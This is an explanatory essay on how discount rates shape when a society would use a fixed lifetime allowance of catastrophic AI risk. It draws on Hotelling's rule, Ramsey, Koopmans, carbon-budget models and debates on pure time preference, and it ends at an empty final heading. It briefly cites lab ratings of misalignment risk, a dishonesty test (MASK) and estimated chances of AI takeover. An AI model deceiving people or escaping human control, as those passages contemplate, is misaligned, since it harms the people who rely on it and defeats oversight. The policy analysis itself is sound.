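# How the choice of discount rate affects when to accept catastrophic AI risk

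## Discount rates and a fixed allowance of catastrophic risk

A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less for each year it is delayed. Governments use one when they decide whether to build a railway or a flood barrier, since the costs fall early and the benefits stretch over decades. Suppose a society thinks that advanced AI carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, and fixes the total chance it will ever accept. It then has to decide whether to take most of that risk in the next few years, in return for early access to whatever powerful AI brings, or hold most of it back for later decades. Discounting seems to favour taking the risk early because it shrinks whatever comes later, but whether it does depends on what goes into the rate and what the society applies it to.

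For example, if the risk allowance, B, is 1%, the society accepts a 1% chance of AI catastrophe in total over all future years, and may divide that 1% among the years however it likes. The allowance excludes asteroids, supervolcanoes and other non-AI risks, which make up a separate background hazard, λ, that people face whatever they do about AI.

### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate, h, measures catastrophic risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, gives the standard definition: the probability that catastrophe strikes in a given month if it has not struck already. A yearly hazard rate is defined the same way. Hazards add up over time, so in Gan's example, twelve months at 0.01 each make a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.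 This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already struck.

When the risk is small, the sum of the yearly hazards nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 means a 0.995% chance of catastrophe, so treating B as a plain sum makes almost no difference. The two numbers differ much more when the risk is large. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

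A society with a fixed allowance of total risk cannot accept a constant hazard for ever. At 0.01% a year, it would use up a 1% allowance in a century, and the accepted hazard would then have to be zero. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives the general result. Under any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, and the total risk stays finite only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If each year's hazard is a fraction b of the previous year's, the total over all future years equals 1/(1 − b) years of risk at the starting level. With b = 0.6 that is two and a half years, so a society with a 1% allowance could start at 0.4% and cut the hazard by 40% every year.

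Here are four ways to use the same 1%:

| Schedule | Hazard in year 1 | Used after 10 years | Used after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 40% a year | 0.4% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| Falls by 5% a year | 0.05% | 0.40% | 0.92% |
| Level for 100 years, then zero | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Zero for 50 years, then level for 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all four rows, there is a 99% chance that AI catastrophe never happens, so someone who cared only about that chance would be indifferent between them. The rows differ in when a catastrophe would happen and when people would get the benefits of taking the risk.

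The society does not fully control the schedule. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues per unit of capability gained. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accrues month by month. A pause in training stops only step hazard. A society that had used 0.6 percentage points of a 1% allowance and then halted all new training would therefore keep using up the remaining 0.4 for as long as the existing systems stayed dangerous and in use.

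### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

Discounting divides a future amount by (1 + rate) once for every year of waiting. A hundred units due in 50 years are worth about 61 today at 1%, 23 at 3% and 9 at 5%. (Economists often use the factor e^(−rt) instead, where r is the rate and t the number of years, which gives 61, 22 and 8.) An amount due in 200 years is worth more than two thousand times as much at 1% as at 5%, and the losses from an extinction extend far beyond 200 years.

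The usual account of what goes into the rate comes from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked it out in 1928 in a paper on how much a nation should save. The Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate, the rate used to discount future goods or money. The first component, ρ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The second, ηg, is the growth term, where g is yearly growth in consumption per person and η is how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra loaf does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. When consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra unit falls by roughly ηg a year.

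With ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, r is 4%, and it is still 3% if ρ is zero. A society can give every generation's welfare equal weight and still discount money, because it expects later recipients to need the money less. Economists who use this formula choose very different values for its parameters, as Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus did for climate change.

There are therefore two discount rates. The rate ρ applies to welfare, such as an hour of toothache in 2076 or a year of someone's life, and the rate r applies to goods. With the numbers above, discounting over 50 years reduces 100 units of welfare to 61 and 100 units of goods to 14. Growth makes an extra loaf matter less to the people who get it, but it doesn't make their toothache hurt less or give any reason to think their lives are worth less. The distinction matters for the allowance because much of what early AI offers is goods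 and services, while an extinction eliminates the welfare of everyone who would have lived.

Analysts often add a third quantity to these two, the hazard rate λ. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that if λ is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). This has the same form as a discount factor, so an analyst can include the chance of extinction in the discount rate by adding λ to ρ. Unlike ρ, λ reduces the weight of a benefit in 2076 only because there may be nobody around to enjoy it.

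### Why use the allowance early?

Front-loading means using most of the allowance in the early years, so the accepted hazard starts high and falls. The first two rows of the table are front-loaded, the first drastically.

The obvious attraction of accepting the risk earlier is that the benefits arrive sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, names medicine, science and the reduction of poverty as fields where AI could do great good. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for slowing development but gives these benefits as one reason not to stop it. How much it is worth to get a benefit sooner depends on the kind of benefit. If a cure arrives in 2030 instead of 2050, twenty more years' worth of patients recover, which is a gain even without discounting. But moving a one-off benefit of fixed size from 2050 to 2030 is a gain only to someone who discounts.

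In Gan's scenario, a lab running at full speed faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the lab first builds up safety knowledge and then follows the same development path later, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Its customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and all of the value of the first two years. That loss looks small next to the drop in risk, but Gan deliberately leaves services and risk in separate units. The inputs are also forecasters' judgments, so the result is more a possible way to lay out the losses from waiting than an estimate of their size.

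Early benefits also reach people alive now. A sixty-year-old today may well gain from a treatment that arrives in ten years, but almost certainly not from one that arrives in fifty. Using the risk allowance later means that much of the benefit goes to people who are not yet born.

Those later people will also probably be richer. With growth of 2% a year, consumption per person in 50 years is 2.7 times today's. The growth term discounts future consumption because the same goods do more for people today, who are poorer. A higher η increases this term, but it also makes extra wealth less worth risking one's life for. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models faster AI-driven growth as raising the extinction hazard up to some limit. In this model, a planner with η above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however large the boost to growth. With η at 1 or below, the planner accepts much more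 risk, and still more when growth is faster.

### Has anyone adopted such an allowance?

No AI developer or regulator seems to have adopted a lifetime allowance. Existing limits apply to one system or one period at a time, and most don't include a probability.

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them and found none that stated the company's risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not make clear what chance of such harm it would accept. The numbers in these frameworks tend to be test scores. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI's framework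 required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Passing both tests does not establish how much risk a model adds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. The company states its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, as "low". In the same month, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for one category of smaller harms from "very low" to "low". Ratings like these can go up or down, but they cannot be added up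 to give a total over several years.

Regulators have mostly built on the companies' own documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to compare their risk estimates with predefined tiers based on model capabilities, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Proposed legislation takes a similar approach. Anthropic's draft for a US law, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would have the government block models based on the size of the harm they threaten. Amodei's five principles for legislation include speed limits on AI that improves itself but no cap on total risk.

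Older industries set probabilistic limits on risk, expressed as rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent a safe landing, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked AI companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control is no greater than one in a hundred million (Euronews, 2025). The 1% allowance would last a million years at that rate and a century at the nuclear limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for a far stricter bound than Russell's. British radiation policy does not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people, so a consistent policy should find a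 risk above 10^(−15) per year of killing everyone even less acceptable.

The discount rate affects when to accept catastrophic risk only if the total allowance is fixed across years, so that accepting more risk in one year leaves less for the others. Under a yearly limit, any allowance left unused in one year can't be carried over, so the discount rate doesn't affect how risk is divided between years.

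The phrase "risk budget" appears in the technical literature, but it usually means something other than a fixed allowance of catastrophic risk. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among a system's datasets, hardware and models and checks it at every instant. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is closer because it lets developers "spend" an overall quantity of risk on different capabilities, though its worked example is a cap of 1% per year.

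*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to setting a total allowance. One proposal would have outside assessors hold each leading company to less than 1% existential risk per month. The group derives this cap from a total, supposing that regulation could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% over the period in which AI overtakes the best human experts, with three companies at the frontier. A 40% chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which comes to 0.95% per company per month when divided among three companies over eighteen months. The group expects the period to last eighteen months at full speed, so if regulation lengthened it, the monthly cap would have to fall or the total would pass 40%. Three companies at the cap would use up a total allowance of 1% in about ten days.

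A real allowance would need a measure of the risk already taken, which does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project notes that an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR contains no quantitative estimates of risk, and Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the whole industry as an open problem. Many developers judge a new model against their previous one or a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total can then climb without anyone noticing. An allowance would also need someone with authority over the total, and no one has that authority yet. Anthropic used to promise to bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise from the current version of its policy, arguing that the risk to society depends on all developers and that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might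 set the pace.

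## How a positive discount rate moves risk towards the present

Suppose that accepting a hazard of h in some year gives a society a benefit b(h) in that year, such as new medicines or cheaper services. Returns diminish: the first sliver of risk goes to the most valuable uses, and each further sliver buys something less valuable. Every year offers the same menu, so b is the same function in 2030 as in 2130. The hazards of all years together cannot exceed the allowance B. A benefit that arrives t years from now counts for e^(−dt) of its value, where d is the discount rate, and the society wants the largest possible total. (Whether d should be the welfare rate ρ or the goods rate r depends on what the risk buys and how rich the recipients are.)

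### The best plan at a positive rate

Suppose a plan accepts a 0.01% risk each year for 100 years, and the discount rate d is 3%. Because the risk is the same every year, the last bit of it brings as much benefit in year 50 as today, before discounting. But a benefit in year 50 counts for only 22% as much as the same benefit today, so moving a little risk from year 50 to today gains 100 units of discounted benefit for every 22 it gives up. Each further move gains less and gives up more, because the more risk a year already has, the less benefit additional risk brings. Moving risk stops being worthwhile when the last bit in year 50 brings 4.5 times as much undiscounted benefit as the last bit today, since 4.5 × 0.22 is about 1.

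The same reasoning applies to any pair of years, so on the best plan

e^(−dt) · b′(h(t)) = μ for every year t.

Here b′(h) is the marginal benefit, the gain from one more unit of hazard in a year that already has a hazard of h. The constant μ is the shadow price of the allowance, the welfare gained from one more unit of allowance. This gain is the same whichever year the society uses the extra unit, because the discounted marginal benefit is equal in every year.

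Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who asked in 1931 how fast the owner of a mine should dig. *Why wait?* (2026) gives the usual form of the rule, which is that the rent on an exhaustible resource (its price minus the cost of extraction) rises at the discount rate. An owner who expected the rent to rise more slowly would do better to dig everything up now and invest the money, while one who expected it to rise faster would leave everything in the ground.

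The marginal benefit of risk corresponds to the rent here, so the benefit needed to justify a risk rises every year. At a 3% discount rate, a risk taken in 50 years must deliver 4.5 times as much benefit per unit of hazard as one that just qualifies today. The factor is 1.6 at 1% and 12 at 5%. *Why wait?* adds that the rule determines only how fast the required benefit grows, and that its level depends on the size of the total risk allowance. A larger allowance lowers the required benefit by the same proportion in every year.

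How quickly the hazard falls also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Let ε be the elasticity of marginal benefit, the percentage by which the marginal benefit falls when the year's hazard rises by 1%. If ε is 1, doubling a year's hazard halves the value of the last sliver, and if ε is 2, doubling the hazard cuts that value to a quarter. With a constant ε, b′(h) = k·h^(−ε) for some constant k. Putting this into the condition above gives

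h(t) = h(0) · e^(−(d/ε)t), where h(0) = (d/ε) · B.

The hazard falls exponentially at the rate d/ε. A hazard that starts at h(0) and falls at this rate adds up to h(0) · ε/d over all years. This sum must equal B, so h(0) = B · d/ε. The society uses its remaining allowance at the rate d/ε per year, and by year T it has used a share 1 − e^(−(d/ε)T) of the total.

With a total allowance of 1%, the formula gives these schedules:

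| Discount rate d | ε | Starting hazard per year | Used in first 10 years | Used in first 50 years | Used in first 100 years | Half used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.010% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 69 years |
| 3% | 1 | 0.030% | 26% | 78% | 95% | 23 years |
| 5% | 1 | 0.050% | 39% | 92% | 99% | 14 years |
| 1% | 2 | 0.005% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 139 years |
| 3% | 2 | 0.015% | 14% | 53% | 78% | 46 years |
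| 5% | 2 | 0.025% | 22% | 71% | 92% | 28 years |

Raising ε from 1 to 2 halves the speed at which the accepted hazard falls, so a 3% discount rate with ε = 2 gives the same plan as a 1.5% rate with ε = 1. Lowering ε makes the hazard fall faster. A fall of 40% a year would require a discount rate d of about 51% if ε is 1, or an ε of about 0.1 if d is 5%. If benefits are proportional to risk, so that ε is zero, any positive discount rate puts the whole risk allowance into the first moment. How benefits vary with risk therefore matters as much as the discount rate, and nobody seems to have estimated ε for AI.

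The formula unrealistically makes the marginal benefit grow without limit as the hazard nears zero, so the society always takes a little more risk and never uses up the allowance. If the marginal benefit is instead finite at zero hazard, the society stops taking risk after a finite time. For example, if the marginal benefit is k/(h + 0.01%), the society uses up the 1% allowance after 115 years at a 1% discount rate, 58 years at 3% and 42 years at 5%.

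Much of what AI might bring, such as a cure, would last longer than a year. Suppose that every benefit, once it starts, recurs each year forever. A benefit that starts in year t then has a discounted value of e^(−dt) · b/d. The factor 1/d is the same for every starting year, so it doesn't change the comparison between years, and the hazard still falls at rate d/ε. Permanence does make a difference if the society plans over a limited horizon. With a 100-year horizon, ε = 1 and no discounting, a benefit that starts in year t lasts for 100 − t years, and the best plan uses 19% of the allowance in the first decade, compared with 10% if each benefit lasted one year.

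The plan may still be unfair. In *Discounting*, the economist Geoffrey Heal states Hotelling's condition as requiring that an extra unit contribute the same to the total whenever people consume it. Consumption of a finite stock falls over time, which makes the growth term ηg negative. Along the best path this term cancels ρ, so the consumption discount rate r is zero whatever ρ is. Heal warns against reading that zero as equal treatment, because consumption can still be very uneven. The allowance can be uneven too. At a 5% discount rate with ε = 1, every year gives the same discounted return at the margin, but the first decade gets 39% of the allowance and the last decade of the century gets 0.4%.

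### Why a zero rate has no best plan

If d is zero, the condition requires the same marginal benefit, and so the same hazard, in every year. Over a fixed period this is easy, for example with a hazard of 0.01% a year for a century or 0.001% a year for a thousand years. It is impossible over an endless future, because any constant hazard above zero eventually adds up to more than the allowance, and a hazard of zero brings no benefit.

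With no discounting, no plan for using the allowance is best, because every plan can be improved. Any plan that uses the allowance must have a higher hazard in some years than in others. Moving a little risk from a riskier year to a safer one increases the total benefit, because returns diminish and the date of a benefit makes no difference. The same step then improves the new plan. With ε = ½, for instance, the total benefit doubles each time the society spreads its allowance over four times as many years.

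In *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, Mitra and Sorger (2015) state this result for a single user of a finite resource and credit it to David Gale's 1967 work. No matter how the user consumes the resource, "there is always a better way".

Part of the trouble with a zero discount rate comes from summing over an endless future. Heal explains that if every generation counts equally, the total is often infinite for many different plans, so comparing totals cannot rank them. The overtaking criterion avoids this problem by ranking one plan above another if its running total moves ahead at some date and stays ahead. But it still doesn't identify a best plan for using the allowance. In the argument above, the improved plan overtakes the original as soon as both of the chosen years have passed, so there is always a better plan.

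Picking a distant end date doesn't help either, because at a zero discount rate the answer depends entirely on the date the society picks. Heal argues that the best plan over a very long period looks, for most of that period, like the best plan over an endless one. That is true at 3%, where ending the problem after 100 years raises the starting hazard only from 0.030% to 0.032%. At zero, there is no best endless plan, and every doubling of the period halves the yearly hazard.

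With any positive discount rate, a best plan exists again. But at 0.1% with ε = 1, the society uses only 1% of its allowance in the first decade and takes almost 700 years to use half. As d approaches zero, so does the hazard in any given year. Heal describes the need for a finite total as a practical reason to discount, but this need is a weak guide to timing because a rate of 0.1% makes the total finite just as 5% does.

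The paradox also depends on having a single decision-maker. Mitra and Sorger analyse a game in which several users draw on the same stock, each for its own benefit, and find a stable outcome even when nobody discounts. This requires that returns not diminish too fast, which for two users means that ε must be below ½. Each user knows that the others will take much of whatever it leaves, so even a perfectly patient user loses by waiting. If ε is one third, their equations imply that two patient users each take 38% of the remaining stock every period, and that three users each take 32%, or 95% in total.

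AI companies that shared one risk allowance, which nobody had divided among them, would be in a similar position. They might use it up quickly without giving future welfare any less weight, so a rush to take risk is poor evidence of a high discount rate. *Why wait?* gives another example of misleading behaviour. People close to subsistence cannot postpone consumption, so standard methods would measure a very high discount rate in them even if their underlying rate were ordinary.

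### Koopmans's doomsday

In *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* (1974), the economist Tjalling Koopmans studied a constant population that depends on a fixed stock of a resource. People need a minimum amount each year, and all life ends when the stock runs out. The population would survive longest by using only the minimum, but people are better off when they use more, with diminishing returns. Koopmans looked for the path of resource use that gives the largest total discounted welfare up to the end.

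Within whatever lifespan the population chooses, discounted marginal welfare must be the same at all times, as in the allowance model. Choosing the lifespan adds a second condition. Living a moment longer adds that moment's welfare but takes resources from every earlier moment. The gain and loss balance when the welfare from the final moment's consumption equals the amount consumed multiplied by its marginal welfare. Both sides refer to the same date, so discounting reduces them by the same factor, and consumption ends at the same level whatever the rate.

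At a zero rate, the population consumes at that level throughout. At a positive rate, its consumption starts higher and declines to that level. A higher rate makes the decline steeper and brings the end earlier.

To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the stock is 100 units, people need at least one unit a year to survive, and welfare is the square root of whatever they use above that minimum. They can then survive for at most 100 years.

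| Discount rate | Use in the first year | Use at the end | Years of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 22 |

Even a planner with no time preference gives up half of the possible years in exchange for a better life in the rest. A planner who discounts at 5% gives up more than half of the remaining years.

In this model, a best plan exists at a zero rate because the survival minimum stops the population from spreading the stock ever thinner. Koopmans had earlier found, in a model of an economy with production, that zero was the smallest rate for which a best path existed. So the paradox of the last section comes from combining a zero rate with a fixed stock that has no minimum use, such as an allowance of risk.

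The arithmetic of early use is similar for the allowance, but running out means something different. A society that has used up its allowance carries on living and only has to stop taking new AI risk. The total chance of catastrophe is the same on every schedule, so a higher discount rate only brings its date forward. With ε = 1, if a catastrophe happens, it comes after an average of 100 years at a discount rate of 1%, 33 years at 3% and 20 years at 5%.

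State hazard, the risk that comes from having dangerous systems in use, would make the two problems more alike. Suppose a society came to depend on AI systems that it could not switch off without ruin, and that added 0.005% of risk a year however careful it was. This hazard would work like Koopmans's minimum, using up a 1% allowance within 200 years, or sooner if the society took extra risk early on. The society would then have to give up the systems or break its own limit. It could break the limit because it chose the allowance and can change it, whereas Koopmans's population cannot increase its resource.

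### Evidence from carbon budgets

No one has run the allowance model with real data, but climate economists use a closely related one. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while staying within a temperature target. Each tonne emitted brings economic benefits, and total emissions must add up to the budget, so the question is again how much to use early.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, first solved a simple version of the problem by hand, in which a planner must stay within a carbon budget up to 2100 at the lowest discounted cost. The best carbon price, which equals the cost of avoiding the last tonne, then rises at the discount rate, as Hotelling's rule requires. A higher discount rate always lowers the starting price.

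They then ran WITCH, a detailed simulation of the world economy and its energy system in which 13 regions each look after their own welfare. They tried seven budgets from 400 to 1,600 billion tonnes, eight average discount rates from 1% to 8%, and three assumptions about technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. That made 168 runs, of which 164 had a solution. For the 1,000-billion-tonne budget with all the removal technology available, the results at two of the rates were:

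| | 2% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $55 | $21 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $289 | $1,093 |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2079 | 2072 |
| Overshoot of the budget | 16% | 46% |

Low early carbon prices lead to more emissions early on. They also bring the net-zero date forward, because a world that has used more of its carbon budget has to stop its net emissions sooner. Overshoot is the amount by which the world exceeds the budget before removing the excess, and the difference between a 46% and a 16% overshoot is about 300 billion tonnes. Across all the runs, each extra percentage point on the discount rate added about 7 percentage points to the overshoot and brought net zero forward by more than two years.

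Even in the detailed model, prices stay close to Hotelling's rule. Over 80 years, $21 grows to about $1,040 at 5% a year and $55 grows to about $270 at 2%, both within 10% of the simulated prices.

Emmerling and colleagues also compared the undiscounted costs that different generations bear as a share of output. At a 5% discount rate, people living from 2080 to 2110 bear about four times the costs of those living from 2020 to 2050. At 2–3%, the two generations bear roughly equal costs. They recommend rates of 2–3%, lower than the 5–6% that most detailed climate models had used.

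These results come from an optimising model, so they don't show that governments behave this way. A model that minimises discounted costs will always postpone some of them. In these runs, the effect stays large when the model includes power stations, competing regions and limits on how fast technology can spread. The runs don't isolate pure time preference, because the team varied both ρ and η to produce the eight rates.

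The large overshoots depend on being able to remove carbon from the air later, but a society with a risk allowance cannot undo a risk it has already taken. The runs with no removal technology are therefore the better match for AI risk. In those runs, each extra percentage point on the discount rate added only 1.6 points to the overshoot, compared with 11.7 points when every technology was available.

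The fixed budget matters too, because without one the discount rate can also change the total risk. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) sets no carbon budget and chooses climate policy by its effect on expected welfare. In its results, a higher discount rate generally led to a less stringent policy, which changed total carbon emissions as well as their timing. A society that fixes its AI risk allowance in advance prevents this, as long as it doesn't use the discount rate to decide how large the allowance should be.

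### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that accepting a unit of risk yields the same benefit in any year. Safety research would change that, because in Gan's model knowledge gained now lowers the hazard of every later system. In the fitted scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. Waiting then yields more benefit from the same allowance of risk.

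Suppose, much more cautiously, that the hazard needed for a given benefit falls by 4% a year, and let d be 3%. If ε is ½, the accepted hazard falls by 2% a year, compared with 6% without the improvement, so the society saves much more of its risk allowance for later. With the same ε, an improvement of 6% a year or more would make it best for the society to keep postponing. If ε is 1, the improvement doesn't change the accepted hazard. If ε is 2, the accepted hazard falls by 3.5% a year instead of 1.5%, which means more early risk. Later generations can then get most of what they want from very little hazard, so the society leaves them less of the allowance. Learning to build AI more safely is therefore a reason to wait only if returns to risk diminish slowly (ε below 1).

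The other, larger omission is that the model adds up every year's benefits as if they were certain to arrive, so a catastrophe in year 5 doesn't reduce the benefits of year 6. A real catastrophe would end those benefits and everything else people would have had, so taking a risk early puts more at stake than taking the same risk late.

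## Pure time preference: whether later welfare should count for less

The formula for dividing the allowance works with any discount rate d, but it doesn't determine which rate a society should choose. For welfare, that rate is pure time preference, ρ. Whether ρ should be above zero is a moral question, and philosophers and economists have argued over it for about a century.

### The case for a zero rate

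Frank Ramsey, whose rule splits the discount rate into pure time preference (ρ) and a growth term, thought ρ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, but gave no further argument. His own attitude may have been more relaxed about discounting. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote his remark elsewhere about the eventual death of the world: "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

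The philosopher Simon Caney argues that being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Andreas Mogensen sets out this argument in order to criticise it in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* (2019), where δ stands for ρ. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference, so the case for setting ρ at zero doesn't depend on wanting to maximise total welfare.

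Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* opens with the costs that one generation can impose on later ones, including accidental deaths from escaped radiation. If a planner discounts deaths at 5% a year, one death now outweighs 39 billion deaths in 500 years, several times the number of people alive today.

Parfit, who later restated his case with the economist Tyler Cowen, accepted that planners often have reason to give later effects less weight, but argued that these reasons concern something other than time. If a benefit may never arrive, the planner should multiply it by its probability. If most later people will be richer, that is a reason to give less weight to benefits for the rich ones, but a single yearly discount rate also gives less weight to benefits for people who will still be poor in 2150.

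Discounting later welfare also gives different weights to people who are alive at the same time, depending on their age. *"Future generations" are already here*, a 2012 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, assumes that people care about their welfare over their whole lives and that generations are 25 years apart. A 3% rate then gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's. Few people would accept a hospital weighting its patients' welfare this way.

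### Special concern for people near to us

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument is invalid. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status, or that everyone else should put her first. In the same way, people today might care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren without thinking that the great-grandchildren matter less in themselves. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. Several economists, including Kenneth Arrow, had already raised the idea. Nicholas Stern, whose own rate of 0.1% a year accounts only for the risk of extinction, has called it the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive rate.

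Parfit objected that special ties make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people think it worse to kill one's own parent than a stranger. Parfit's stronger objection is that people owe something even to strangers, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. A constant yearly discount rate eventually violates this limit. At 1.5% a year, welfare in 500 years counts for 1/1,710 as much as welfare today. Mogensen concludes that nobody should discount this much unless they would also put one of their own people ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he regards as excessive clan loyalty.

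Special concern therefore supports a rate that starts above zero and falls towards it, which greatly changes the plan for the allowance. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight of later welfare never drops below a tenth of its present level, and that the part above this floor shrinks by 3% a year. If ε, which measures how fast returns to risk diminish, is 1 and the society plans for a thousand years, it uses 22% of its allowance in the first 50 years, compared with 78% at a constant 3%. Over an endless future it has no best plan, as at a zero rate, because the weight of later welfare never approaches zero.

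A falling rate also creates conflict between generations. Today's plan would discount only slightly between 2130 and 2180, but people alive in 2130 will feel about their own children as people do now, and will want to use the remaining allowance faster. Ramsey kept his rate constant to avoid this kind of conflict. The philosopher John Broome thinks a planner is irrational if their valuations foreseeably conflict over time. Mogensen replies that consistency is required of a single mind. Two people who disagree are not inconsistent, and a society replaces nearly all its members over a century. The society may therefore not be irrational, but today's plan still works only if people in 2130 keep to it.

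It's also unclear whose kin should count. Most people have no closer tie to a stranger born in 2040 than to one born in 2140. Mogensen responds by treating everyone alive today as one group. He imagines two parents who are strangers to each other. Each has a child who is drowning, and a third person is drowning too. The parents can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither parent has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Humanity as a whole may likewise have reason to put the next generation, its children, ahead of later ones. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to the group and whether it can act as one.

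Even if he is right, special concern for the next generation doesn't clearly favour taking AI risk early, because its members would enjoy the early benefits but would also be among the victims of an early catastrophe.

### Respect for people's own preferences

Many people prefer to have good things sooner, and a planner who respects preferences might respect that one too. This argument has some force within a single life. A basketball fan may have no good reason to prefer that the Knicks win in 2022 instead of 2030, but Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) points out that there is no good reason to support the Knicks in the first place. The post argues that this doesn't carry over to trade-offs between generations. If a planner moves a benefit from people born in 2100 to people born in 2000, no one is choosing between earlier and later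 parts of their own life, so there is no such preference to respect. Some economists also appeal to preferences by inferring ρ from market interest rates.

A person can also seem impatient because she may not live to receive a later benefit. Someone with a 2% chance of dying each year has a 67% chance of being alive in 20 years. Even if she gave every year of her life equal weight, she would value a treatment due in 20 years at two-thirds of the same treatment now. Her risk of dying gives society no reason to discount the treatment, because somebody else will use it if she dies before it arrives.

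A planner who counted only people already alive would be in her position. If those people died at 1.5% a year, such a planner with ε = 1 and no pure time preference would use half the allowance in 46 years.

### The saving that a zero rate demands

Koopmans and Arrow objected to the sacrifice a zero rate would require of the present generation, and Ramsey's numbers illustrate the problem. In his model, a community saves until it reaches the highest possible level of enjoyment, which he calls bliss. His rule is that savings, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between bliss and present enjoyment.

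Ramsey applies his saving rule to a family with £500 a year. In his illustrative table, spending £200 gives an enjoyment of 3, bliss is 8, and an extra pound at that level of spending is worth 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, since 300 × 1/60 = 5, the difference between 8 and 3. The family therefore saves 60% of its income, which Ramsey admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

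Optimal saving falls quickly as the rate of pure time preference, ρ, rises above zero. If the interest rate i and η are both constant, Ramsey's equations imply that a community whose only income is from capital should save a share (i − ρ)/(ηi) of that income. With i at 4% and η at 1.5, the share is 67% when ρ is zero, 50% when ρ is 1% and 33% when ρ is 2%.

Raising η also reduces the sacrifice demanded of the present generation. With η at 3 and ρ at zero, the share of income to be saved falls to a third. If it is wrong to demand more than, say, a fifth of one generation's income for the sake of later ones, a planner can instead impose that limit directly and keep ρ at zero. A positive ρ is a clumsy substitute for such a limit because it also gives less weight to harms to later people that the present generation could avoid with almost no sacrifice.

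The objection is weaker for the risk allowance than for saving. A society that holds back on AI risk gives up gains it doesn't yet have, whereas Ramsey's family has to live on £200 out of an income of £500. Giving up those gains is still a serious loss for people with illnesses that AI might have cured in time.

### What experts recommend

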